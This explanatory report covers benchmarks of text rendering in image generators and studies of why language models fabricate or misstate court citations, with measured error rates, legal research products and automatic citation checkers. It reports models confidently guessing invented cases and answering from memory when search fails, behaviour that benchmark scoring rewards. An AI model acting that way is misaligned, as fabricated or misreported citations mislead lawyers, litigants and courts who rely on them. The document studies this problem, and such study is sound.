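| Model (year) | English, easiest | English, hardest | Chinese, easiest | Chinese, hardest | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
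| GPT Image 1 (2025) | 75.8 | 37.9 | 30.5 | 9.1 | 37.9 |
| GPT Image 1.5 (2025) | 97.3 | 77.2 | 39.2 | 18.2 | 58.0 |
| GPT Image 2 (2026) | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 99.4 |

The table may understate the progress, because GPT Image 2 ran on its low quality setting and the older models on high. GPT Image 2 averages only four points more than GPT Image 1 on CVTG-2K, but the gap on *UltraText Bench* is 61 points. Anyone who followed only the older benchmark would have missed most of the change. The best model is already close to saturating the newer one.

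These scores are ratings, not percentages of correct characters. The closest figure to a rate of error-free documents is the 83.6% of GPT Image 2's pictures that received full marks on all six ratings. That figure could be too high or too low. One picture of computer code got full marks despite visibly damaged small letters, while another picture got zero for accuracy although it clearly contained some of the requested text. Ten people helped evaluate the ratings, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed with the model that gave them.

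Sharp lettering was a poor sign of correct wording. Z-Image-Turbo, a faster version of the generator Z-Image, scored about 4 points higher than the original on clarity but 15 points lower on text accuracy. Someone who only glanced at the pictures could prefer the less accurate version.

*TEXTCANVASBENCH* (Zhaoqianqian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on prompts based on 1,600 real posters, slides, signs, screens and other pictures containing text. The prompts had a median of 240 characters in 17 separate pieces. The models were scored on the shape of the letters, the accuracy of the complete text, the layout and the meaning. With English prompts, GPT Image 2 scored 97.7 for letter shapes, 97.0 for layout and 99.0 for meaning, but only 70.8 for the complete text.

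The last figure is much worse than the 99% scores elsewhere, partly because it penalizes extra and repeated text, which LongText-Bench and LongLongTextBench ignore. A generator that adds a plausible slogan to a poster loses points even if every requested word is correct. The score for meaning is based on checks of individual facts, such as whether a price belongs to the right product, and nearly all of these checks passed. Most of the discrepancies in the text therefore seem to have been harmless, although they might matter to a client who had approved the exact wording.

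An image can also have every word right but the meaning wrong. Zhaoqianqian and colleagues swapped pieces of text within correct pictures, putting labels beside the wrong objects. Text accuracy fell by 0.2 points, while the score for matching text to objects fell by 100. One generator made this kind of mistake on its own, drawing the requested figures of 2.0% and 0.5% correctly but labeling them as inflation instead of economic growth.

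### What still goes wrong

Image generators can get facts wrong in long text that they would get right in short text. Zhaoqianqian and colleagues chose four facts in each of 12 scenes and increased the surrounding text from 256 to 1,024 characters. The share of facts preserved fell by about 13 percentage points for Seedream 5.0 Pro and about 23 points for the openly released Boogu-Image, though both estimates have wide uncertainty. On one menu, Seedream changed a price of 12 yuan "per skewer" to 12 yuan "per portion", an error that spelling checkers don't catch.

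The strongest models lost almost no accuracy. Across 48 pictures each in this experiment, GPT Image 2 preserved 189 of 192 facts and Nano Banana Pro preserved 191. At least 45 of GPT Image 2's pictures therefore had all four facts right, as did 47 of Nano Banana Pro's. But the 48 pictures covered only 12 scenes, so the true failure rate could be a good deal higher than in these results.

Small type remains a weak point, partly because of compression. Automatic scores are also least reliable there, as the full marks for damaged code show. LongLongTextBench resizes every picture to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels before reading it, which can blur fine print that was sharp in the original. This may cause some of the apparent errors on its longest pages.

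There is little evidence about how well image generators render languages other than English and Chinese. In June 2026, *WeGenBench* (2026) still described non-English characters and dense layouts as a significant challenge. GPT Image 2's results in *UltraText Bench* suggest that the best generators have since overcome this problem in Chinese, but they don't show how well GPT Image 2 writes Thai or Arabic. *GlyphPrinter* (2026) introduced a test in seven languages, including Korean, Thai and Vietnamese. It has 370 cases in all, which is enough to identify a bad generator but too few to confirm that a generator is good.

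*GlotOCR Bench* (2026) tested reading programs on sentences in 158 scripts and found that virtually all of the programs consistently failed on scripts that are scarce on the web. Only people who know such a script can tell whether an automatic score is low because the generator drew nonsense or because the reading program couldn't recognize correct letters.

Editing an existing picture also requires leaving everything outside the edit unchanged. A generator asked to correct a price might misspell the address below it. Scores on CVTG-2K, LongText-Bench and the newer tests don't carry over to editing, because every picture in those tests is generated from a prompt alone. *MULTITEXTEDIT* (2026) covers edits in 12 languages, including Arabic and Hebrew, which are written from right to left, and Yoruba, which marks tone with accents. In *AI text rendering*, the design-software company IMG.LY advises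 customers to avoid the problem by keeping headlines as separate, editable text on top of the picture. IMG.LY sells an editor that does this, but the advice is sound whenever a single wrong letter would be a serious problem.

Generators do much worse when they have to work out the text themselves. In *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) wrote deliberately hard prompts, such as one for a sheet of paper with 12 rhyming lines that all end in "-ation". A picture passes only if it meets every requirement. On the prompts about text, Nano Banana Pro passed 41.5% and GPT-Image-2.5 passed 30.4%, up from 11.4% for GPT Image 1.

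Much of this difficulty is unrelated to drawing letters. GPT-Image-2.5's pass rate doubled to 62.2% when the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first. GPT-6 Astra scored slightly higher, at 65.4%, by writing a web page that displays the text in ordinary fonts. Users can get some of the benefit of prompt rewriting by deciding the exact wording before they ask for a picture.

### The lengths and scripts that are reliable

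LongLongTextBench is the best basis for judging how reliability varies with text length, because it scores every picture a model generates. The table below converts GPT Image 2's results into mistakes per page. Word and character counts are approximate, and the last column assumes that errors are independent.

| Page | Length | Found | Missing per page | Pages with nothing missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
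| Short English | 80 words | 99.8% | 0.2 | 85% |
| Medium English | 220 words | 99.8% | 0.4 | 64% |
| Long English | 520 words | 97.3% | 14 | under 0.1% |
| Short Chinese | 400 characters | 99.4% | 2.4 | 9% |
| Medium Chinese | 1,000 characters | 99.2% | 8 | under 0.1% |
| Long Chinese | 1,500 characters | 98.2% | 27 | under 0.1% |

The real shares of error-free pages are probably higher, because errors cluster, but image generators still can't be relied on to get a full page of text perfect on the first attempt.

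The best generators now usually render English text of up to about 80 words correctly. If a generator gets 99.8% of words right, about 96% of 20-word posters would have no errors, so a person checking the result would seldom need a second attempt. IMG.LY's test of 15 models is consistent with this. Three models (FLUX.2 pro, GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana Pro) drew every required string exactly in 24 runs, on prompts for a logo, a poster headline, a product label and a neon sign. But 24 runs without an error can't rule out a failure rate of 12%.

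The evidence doesn't support printing 20-word posters unchecked. They need 99.95% accuracy per word, which means a quarter as many errors as LongLongTextBench found. GPT Image 2 may already be that accurate if most of its recorded errors are misreadings of correct text, but the test's reading is too noisy to show it.

Image generators render Chinese reliably only over shorter lengths. If GPT Image 2 is as accurate on signs and notices as it is on short pages, it would get about 89% of 20-character signs right, but only about 55% of 100-character notices. In 2025, generators rendered French passages of up to 400 characters nearly as well as English ones, so short French text can probably be treated like English. These benchmarks offer no comparable evidence for scripts such as Arabic, Thai or Hebrew, so someone who reads the language should check every image.

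## Why do language models invent or misstate court cases?

A citation of an American court decision contains several facts in one line. Liu and colleagues give this example of a hallucinated citation: *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993).

| Part | In the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Case name | In re Grand Jury Subpoenas | The parties or the subject of the case |
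| Volume | 995 | The book within the series |
| Reporter | F.2d | The series, here the Federal Reporter, second series |
| Page | 348 | Where the decision begins |
| Pinpoint page | 352–53 | The passage the writer relies on |
| Court | 2d Cir. | The federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont |
| Year | 1993 | When the court decided the case |

The parts fit together. The reporter is right for the court, the volume is right for the year, and the pinpoint page comes shortly after the first page. But the reference belongs to a different case, *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

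A language model writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next token. From many thousands of citations, it can learn which reporters go with which courts, which volumes go with which years, and what case names sound like, even if it has learned nothing about the case it is citing. The page number follows no such pattern. Suppose a model produces the right volume, which has 1,500 pages, but hasn't learned where the case begins. Any number up to 1,500 will look as plausible as a remembered one, but a random guess has a 1 in 1,500 chance of being right. If the volume contains 150 decisions, about one guess in ten will hit the first page of some other case, and anyone who looks up the citation will find a real decision under a different name.

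### Five kinds of error

Liu and colleagues sorted the citation errors that courts have discussed into five types.

| Error | Example | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | *Graham v. Nyquist* (1974), which matches no real case | Look up the reference |
| Mismatched name | *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services*, with the database number of *Dolberry v. Jakob* | Look up the reference and compare the names |
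| Wrong pinpoint page | 830 F.3d at 511, instead of 514 | Open the decision at that page |
| Misquotation | A sentence in quotation marks that *Chambers v. NASCO* does not contain | Search the decision for the exact words |
| Misrepresented content | *Blackwell v. Eskin*, cited for a rule on proving the exact wording of a defamatory statement, which it does not discuss | Read the decision |

Four of the examples come from court filings. The example with the wrong page number comes from Liu and colleagues, who altered a real citation to test automatic checkers. A federal court in Ohio warned a lawyer who had left out pinpoint page numbers that it would disregard citations without them. Liu and colleagues also made misquotations for their test by replacing a word or two with synonyms, so that "falls within those carve-outs" became "resides within those exclusions". The meaning is the same,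 but the words in quotation marks are no longer the court's.

Liu and colleagues count a citation as hallucinated only if it has either of the first two errors. A model could therefore have a hallucination rate of zero and still misquote or misrepresent every case it cites.

### Facts that are rare in the training text

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why models fill gaps in their knowledge with falsehoods. It compares writing with an easier task, sorting statements into true and false. A tester can use a language model to sort statements by counting each one as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The paper proves that the model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when sorting, less some corrections. For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, a model can't sort true from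 false unless it has seen the fact.

The next step is to estimate how many facts it has not seen. The mathematician Alan Turing devised a method for this. The share of a sample made up of things that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next thing will be entirely new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

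error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, *m* is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), and *N* is the number of training examples. The last term, *δ*, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the true frequencies (its miscalibration). If *s* is 20% and *N* is a billion, the two middle terms subtract about one percentage point, which leaves about 19% minus *δ*.

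A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but its *δ* is large because its probabilities differ greatly from those of the training text. Pretraining pushes *δ* toward zero, but later training doesn't have to, so Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that all language models must hallucinate. For example, a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database and declines to answer any others would never hallucinate.

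Court citations fit this theory only in part, because a model can infer the reporter and the approximate volume. The page number and the content of the decision are harder to infer, which makes them closer to birthdays. Thousands of documents cite a landmark case, while a routine ruling may appear in the training text once or not at all. If rarity is the cause, errors should be most common for obscure cases.

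Dahl, Magesh and colleagues had already found this pattern in *Large Legal Fictions* (2024). They asked four models questions about randomly chosen federal cases, such as who wrote the opinion and what the court decided. GPT-4 hallucinated least often, on 58% of questions, and Llama 2 most often, on 88%. The models did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on cases from district courts, the lowest federal courts. They also did better on prominent cases than on obscure ones.

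Those models are now several generations old, so the rates are out of date. They were also partly estimates. For questions with no simple answer key, such as what a case decided, Dahl and colleagues asked twice and looked for contradictions, a method that misses any error a model repeats. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of these case descriptions by hand against Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and could confirm only 42 as free of hallucination.

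### Tests that reward a guess

Rarity explains why a model lacks a fact, but not why it answers anyway. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 5% chance of guessing correctly, a guess earns 0.05 points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so any chance of being right makes guessing the better strategy. Of the ten widely used benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit. Developers who train models to do well on such tests may be training them to guess instead of admitting uncertainty.

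They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If a model is right with probability *p*, its expected score from answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. In the earlier example of a lawyer's costs, a correct citation that nobody checks saves about $17 of work, and a fabricated one costs $50,000, or 3,000 times as much. With that ratio as the penalty, a model should offer an unchecked citation only if the citation is more than 99.97% likely to be correct.

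This part of the explanation is less well supported than the mathematics of rare facts. Kalai and colleagues show that guessing is the best strategy under the usual scoring, but they did not train models under different scoring rules to see whether the guessing stopped. Tests that record refusals separately from mistakes provide some evidence on whether models can learn to decline to answer instead of guessing.

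### Recalling the cases that one court cited

Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026), in *LegalCiteBench*, tested 21 models closed-book, meaning that the models had to answer from their training, without search or a database. The benchmark has about 24,000 questions built from 1,000 American court opinions. In the main task, a lawyer describes a client's situation and asks for relevant cases. In one question, the client was a passenger in a car that police in New Jersey had searched without a warrant after a traffic stop. The answer key is the cases that the court cited in the real opinion, more than a dozen in this example.

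No model scored above 7 out of 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, did best with 6.80. It also led on a second task, in which the lawyer supplied some of the cases and asked for the rest, with 6.35. Size helped only a little, with Llama-3.1-70B scoring 3.82 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scoring 1.47. SaulLM-54B, a model trained specially on legal text, scored 3.77.

These scores measure how closely a model's citations match the court's, so they don't mean that 93% of the citations were fabricated. The measure, called F1, combines precision (the share of the model's citations that the court also used) with recall (the share of the court's citations that the model found) in the formula 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Suppose the court cited 20 cases, and a model names five real and relevant ones, only one of which the court used. Precision is 20% and recall is 5%. An answer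 that might satisfy a lawyer would therefore score only 8 out of 100, which is still higher than any model in the study scored. The models also had to stop after 400 tokens, which limited how much of a long list they could reproduce.

Chen and colleagues say that the answer key doesn't include every acceptable authority. Reviewers sorted a sample of the citations that weren't in the key into invented cases, garbled references to real cases, real but irrelevant cases, and real cases that might be relevant. The paper doesn't give counts for the four groups, so the benchmark shows that models can't reproduce a court's list from memory, but not how often they invent cases.

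The same problem affects the benchmark's "misleading answer rate", which is the share of answers scoring at most 40 points that name at least one specific citation or case instead of declining. It was above 94% for 20 models and 89% for GPT-5 mini. The hypothetical answer with five real and relevant cases would count as misleading. The instructions also told the models to act as legal research experts and list the authorities directly, which gave them little encouragement to decline.

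Chen and colleagues therefore tried a different instruction on three small open models, telling them not to guess if they weren't certain of a citation, but to say that they could not verify it. Each model answered 9,798 questions with and without this instruction.

| Model | Misleading answer rate, ordinary prompt | With the instruction not to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 63% |
| Qwen3-14B | 90% | 70% |
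| Mistral-7B | 100% | 98% |

The instruction reduced guessing in two of the three models and barely affected the third. It did not make the citations more accurate, and F1 scores stayed near zero with either prompt. A model that can answer almost no questions correctly should decline almost all of them, so even the best result here is poor.

Chen and colleagues also conclude that models are better at checking citations than at recalling them, but the scoring rules weaken that conclusion. On the task of finding errors in a citation, a model would score 40 out of 100 by always reporting an error and never correcting one, and 16 of the 21 models scored between 41 and 48. Scores reached 96 on another task, which asked whether a lawyer could cite a certain case for a legal principle. But in the published example with a wrong case, the question names the right one, so a model could spot the mismatch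 without knowing either decision.

### Knowledge and restraint can move apart

The models in *LegalCiteBench* are at least a generation old. The best evidence on guessing by current models comes from a broader test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its first version, which had 6,000 questions in six fields, including law. One question asks which 2020 Privy Council case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Models have no search tools and are told to answer only if they are confident. Another model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

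The benchmark's hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all answers that are not fully correct:

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

One measure is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. The share of all questions it gets wrong can be much lower. A separate net score subtracts the percentage of incorrect answers from the percentage of correct ones, so declining to answer doesn't lower the score.

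Results from late 2026 show that accuracy and hallucination rate need not improve together. *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, compared with 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its accuracy rose by only four points, so most of the improvement came from declining to answer more often rather than from answering more questions correctly. Artificial Analysis (2026) also found that Claude Fable 5.1 set a record for accuracy but was more likely than Claude Fable 5 to give a wrong answer rather than decline.

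| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 24% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | 12% | 67 |

The shares of wrong answers, the net scores in the first two rows and the hallucination rate in the last row are calculated from the other figures. The last row uses a newer question set, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it, so the change of questions is unlikely to explain Claude Fable 5.2's higher accuracy.

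Claude Fable 5.2 has the best accuracy and net score on the new version, but two versions of Gemini 4, called Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B is next, at 8%. Its name suggests that it has only 1.7 billion parameters, too few to store many rare facts, so its rate is presumably low because it often declines to answer. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero but be useless. Its net score would also be zero, which would have ranked fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025.

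For someone who needs citations, the important figure is the share of the answers a model gives that are wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 gives about 12 wrong answers for every 79 right ones, so about 13% of its answers are wrong. If Gemini 4 Carbon got half the questions right, about 4% of its answers would be wrong. The questions are deliberately hard and most have nothing to do with law, so neither figure is an error rate for citations. Still, both are more than a hundred times the error rate of one in 3,000 that the lawyer in the example could accept.

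The results address part of Kalai and colleagues' complaint. Developers can evidently make a model guess much less without making it less accurate, and at least one prominent ranking now rewards them for doing so. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test 10% of the weight in the company's overall index, and avoiding hallucination a separate 5%.

### What a case-law database fixes, and what it leaves

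Retrieval means fetching documents from a database or the web and giving them to the model before it answers. It helps with rare facts because the model can copy a decision's name, volume and page from the text instead of recalling them. This should prevent most non-existent cases and mismatched names, provided that the model searches, finds the right decision and reads it correctly.

A model may not search even when a database is available. Jackson and colleagues point out that poorly calibrated models use tools when they don't need them and fail to use them when they do. A model that is confident of an invented citation is not prompted to look it up, so being able to tell when to hold back still matters. Knowledge also helps, because a model that doesn't recognize a term or abbreviation will search for the wrong thing.

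The search may also return the wrong decision. Search programs usually look for text that resembles the question, but a decision that closely resembles it can come from another state or no longer be good law. Even when the search returns the right decision, the model can misread it. Judges summarize both sides' arguments before they rule, and a model may report the losing side's argument as the court's conclusion.

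In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues measured how often commercial legal research products hallucinated. They put more than 200 legal questions to LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. The questions covered general research, points on which courts disagree, recent changes in the law and simple facts about cases, and some rested on false premises. People graded the answers, counting one as a hallucination if it stated the law wrongly or cited a source that did not support it.

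The products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, and Westlaw's had the highest rate. GPT-4 without retrieval did so on 43%, so retrieval reduced the errors but was far from eliminating them. In one answer, Lexis+ AI presented the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current, although the Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022. Ask Practical Law AI accepted a question's false premise that Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the decision legalizing same-sex marriage, when she had joined it.

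Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis both objected to the study. The only Thomson Reuters product tested in the first version was Ask Practical Law AI, which the company said was not meant for case law research. The researchers then got access to its Westlaw product and tested that too, and it did worse than Ask Practical Law AI. Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests, based on how customers used the product, had found about 90% accuracy. LexisNexis said it had promised real linked citations, not perfect answers.

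These objections are partly valid. Many of the questions were meant to be difficult, so the rates don't describe ordinary research. They are also rates per answer, not per citation, and they include errors of law in which every cited case was real, though those errors also mislead a lawyer who relies on the answer. The study's age is now a greater limitation, because the researchers tested the products in spring 2024 and the language models available to such products have since improved a great deal. The study is still good evidence that retrieval doesn't eliminate errors, but not of how many remain today.

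In 2026, Liu and colleagues connected general-purpose models to case-law searches to check citations rather than write briefs. Their system keeps a written record of its current assessment of each citation, chooses what to look up next, and updates the record after each search. It was tested on 1,300 short texts, most of them excerpts from real briefs, with errors planted in half of those excerpts. With GPT-5 (2025), the system took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt.

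With access to the searches, GPT-5 caught 84% of the errors, an increase of 26%. The system reliably found non-existent cases and mismatched names. It also caught 95% of the misquotations and 83% of the misrepresented cases, but only 53% of the wrong pinpoint pages. This was partly because it couldn't always get the printed reporters' page numbers, which are needed to check a pinpoint page.

The system also raised many false alarms. Its F1 score of 55% implies a precision of about 41%, so roughly six in ten of the citations it flagged were not among the planted errors. Someone has to look up each of those cases to find out whether the citation is wrong.

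## Are legal citation errors becoming rarer?

Language models fabricate citations much less often than the early ChatGPT models did, but the improvement hasn't been steady. Liu and colleagues at Princeton gave the same legal drafting assignments to eight successive ChatGPT models. The share of false citations fell from about 25% to about 1%, then rose to more than 6%. Later tests let models search case law, which helps a great deal, but these tests grade whole answers and don't count false citations. Counts from court records include only the false citations that a judge has noticed.

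### Eight ChatGPT models on the same 92 assignments

The Princeton researchers worked backward from court filings that contained AI hallucinations to prompts that could have produced those filings. In one prompt, the user gives facts about a plaintiff's income and lawsuit and asks for relevant cases and an objection to a judge's recommendation that she pay court fees. The researchers gave 92 such prompts to each of eight models, from GPT-3.5 in 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025, all of which had been the default for people using ChatGPT without paying. The models produced more than 8,000 citations, about 11 per document. The researchers looked these up in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions.

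| Model | Hallucinated citations | 20-citation briefs with none |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | about 25% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o, best release (mid-2024) | 1.23% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 (late 2025) | 6.57% | 26% |

The last column assumes that errors are independent, so the real shares are probably higher. For federal appeal briefs with 87 citations, the same calculation gives a clean share of 34% for GPT-4o and 0.3% for GPT-5.1.

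The rise in the false citation rate from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 is unlikely to be chance. Liu and colleagues resampled their data and estimated that a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 1,000 times. The evidence is a little weaker than that figure suggests, because false citations cluster in particular documents and there were only 92 documents per model. The comparison also uses the best of several GPT-4o releases, and the lowest of several noisy rates is usually partly luck. Still, if each model wrote about 1,000 citations, roughly 12 of GPT-4o's were false, compared with 66 of GPT-5.1's.

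The hallucination rates leave out wrong pinpoint pages, misquotations and misrepresented cases, so they are a lower bound on all citation errors. But they would also include typing mistakes, such as one in a pre-2022 brief in which a human lawyer cited *Vela v. City of Houston* as 216 F.3d 659 instead of 276 F.3d 659.

Liu and colleagues don't say whether the models could search the web during the experiment. If search was off, the experiment measured what the models could recall, and someone using ChatGPT with search on may have seen fewer false citations. If search was on, GPT-5.1's error rate of 6.57% is more worrying, because the model could have checked its references and still got about one in 15 wrong.

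Newer models also cite more cases per document. If the error rate stays at 1.23% per citation, going from 10 citations to 20 lowers the share of documents with no errors from 88% to 78%. The cases they cite are less well known, too. Other courts had cited the median case in GPT-3.5's documents more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for one GPT-4o model. Models recall obscure cases less accurately, and people take longer to verify them. But obscurity doesn't easily explain GPT-5.1's higher error rate, because the GPT-4o models cited the least-known cases and one of them had the lowest error rate.

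The experiment tested the models OpenAI gave free users, which were not always its best. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson therefore conclude only that hallucination rates are probably not improving for free or low-cost models. GPT-5.1 is now a year old, and the experiment includes no model from Anthropic or Google.

### Tests of systems with search

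In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI published *VLAIR*, which compared lawyers with AI products that can search for sources. *VLAIR* put 200 questions about US law to ChatGPT and three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers supplied by an American firm answered the same questions and could use any research tool except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%.

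Sources account for 40% of that score, accuracy for 50%, and clear, usable writing for 10%. The sources score depends on whether citations are valid, relevant and sufficient. Both invented cases and real cases that are weak or irrelevant lower it, so it can't be converted into a rate of false citations. The specialist products averaged six points more than ChatGPT on sources but had the same accuracy. When ChatGPT couldn't find a judgment, it sometimes said so and then answered from memory, which could still earn partial credit.

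Vals AI attributes part of the lawyers' lower score to their shorter answers, which left out elements the graders were looking for. The lawyers also had fewer answers that scored zero, so their lower score doesn't show that they were less careful with citations. The selection of products may also have favored AI, since any vendor could withdraw before publication. Of the three largest AI legal research platforms, vLex withdrew, and Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis never took part, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025).

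Vals AI's next test is much stricter. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes 413 questions written by practicing lawyers, each with a list of about nine things a correct answer must contain. An answer passes only if it contains all of them and every source it cites is valid. The models can search the web and CourtListener, read the documents they find, and take up to three hours per question.

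One question concerns a Virginia trucking company that leased two refrigerated trailers. The trailers broke down, their manufacturer has gone bankrupt, and the company wants to know whether it can stop paying the firm that owns them. Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.6 both failed the question. Claude cited eight sources, all valid, but missed one of the 12 required points. Kimi made all 12 points after 174 searches and other steps, but cited no sources.

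Claude Opus 4.8 was the best of the 13 models that Drozdov and colleagues tested, all released between February and June 2026. It earned 85% of the available points but passed only 43% of the questions. If it had an independent 85% chance of making each of nine points in a question, it would have passed about 23% of them, so its omissions were concentrated in some questions.

Most failures had causes other than false citations. Across all models, 27.2% of answers passed, and another 4.3% made every required point but failed the check on sources. About one in seven otherwise correct answers therefore had a problem with its sources. The models cited about seven sources per answer on average, which implies a failure rate of roughly 2% per source if failures are independent.

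That estimate is rough. It includes answers with no sources, like Kimi K2.6's, and links that didn't lead to the document the model named. Many of the sources are statutes or regulations, not cases. It also leaves out answers that failed for other reasons, which may have had worse citations. But even at a 2% error rate, only about two-thirds of documents with 20 citations would have no citation errors.

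Models need search to do this kind of work well. When Drozdov and colleagues took away the tools and allowed one attempt, Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate fell from 43% to 9%, and every model without tools did worse than every model with them. More searching didn't reliably help, though. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 29 tool calls per question, while Kimi K2.6 averaged 112 and passed 15.5% of the questions.

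### The standings in November 2026

Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) ranks newer models on 208 of the 413 questions, which the company keeps private. A second Vals AI ranking, *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), uses a benchmark from the legal software company Harvey. Each of its 120 tasks requires finished legal work based on client files and counts as done only if the work meets every criterion.

| Model | Legal research questions passed (November 5) | Harvey tasks completed (November 19) |
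|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.8% | 17.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.3% | not listed |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.8% | 27.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50.5% | 9.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.4% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | not listed | 16.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | not listed | 5.0% |

Gemini 4 Carbon leads the research ranking. It passed 116 of 208 questions, while three other models passed 115. With so few questions, each score has a standard error of more than three percentage points, so the order at the top means very little.

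Progress since the spring has varied between developers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from February 2026, passed 21% of the research questions, and Gemini 4 Carbon passes 56%. OpenAI's score rose from 40% for GPT-5.5 to 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to 39% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra may have scored lower because it is more cautious, not necessarily because it invents more cases. On general knowledge questions, it was much more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to say when it didn't know, and a more cautious model may leave out points that the legal benchmark requires.

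Harvey's benchmark provides almost no evidence about citations. Harvey says the tasks use a closed set of documents, such as contracts and emails, and Vals AI ran them without internet access. The low completion rates reflect the number of criteria per task more than their difficulty. Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria and completed 27% of the tasks, while GPT-6.2 Astra met 94.6% and completed 16%. If each task had about 34 independent criteria and a model had to meet all of them, the expected completion rates would be about 28% and 15%.

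The research ranking is closer to the subject, but its conditions differ from those in the Princeton experiment. Gemini 4 Carbon took an average of 52 minutes and cost $8.74 per question, while a free chatbot drafts a motion much faster and more cheaply. Many people who file their own court documents will therefore benefit from better results on this ranking only after a delay, if developers add the same searching and checking to the free product.

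### What an AI checker could do for a law clerk

Another way to reduce errors is to check citations after a model or a person has written them. Law clerks, who help judges review filings, already do some of this by hand. In LePhantomCite, the Princeton team's test of automatic checking, GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the planted errors. Its F1 score, which also takes false alarms into account, was 55.0%.

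Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Claude Opus 4.8. It caught only 62.8% of the errors, but 76% of its warnings were correct, compared with 41% of GPT-5's. As a result, Claude Code had the best F1 score, 68.8%.

Those shares depend on how common errors are. About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark contain an error, which is far more than in most real filings. Suppose a clerk receives a filing with 100 citations, five of them wrong, and each checker flags correct citations at the same rate as in the benchmark.

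| Checker | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1 | 38 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

With GPT-5, the clerk would have to check about 42 warnings instead of 100 citations, and would still miss one of the five errors on average. Claude Code would give only nine warnings but miss two errors. With either tool, the clerk couldn't safely accept a filing just because the checker found nothing wrong. A clerk who only wants to identify suspicious filings might prefer Claude Code, since it gives fewer false alarms and a single confirmed fabrication is enough to question the rest of the filing.

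Many false alarms come from gaps in CourtListener, the free database. It had no record of about a tenth of the citations that Liu and colleagues collected from real briefs. Of the 132 correct citations in the test that were missing from it, GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25% and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66%, apparently treating a missing record as proof of fabrication. A clerk with a Westlaw subscription could dismiss most such alarms quickly, but a litigant without one might not be able to. This is less of a problem in Canada because a free public database covers all of the country's courts.

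GPT-5 caught every non-existent case and every mismatched name in the test, which is encouraging, since courts punish these errors most visibly. But the test had only about 90 of them, so the result is still consistent with a miss rate of 3%. The planted non-existent cases were also unusually easy to recognize, because the researchers gave them made-up reporters, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th", to make sure they didn't exist. A real hallucination usually has a plausible reporter and volume.

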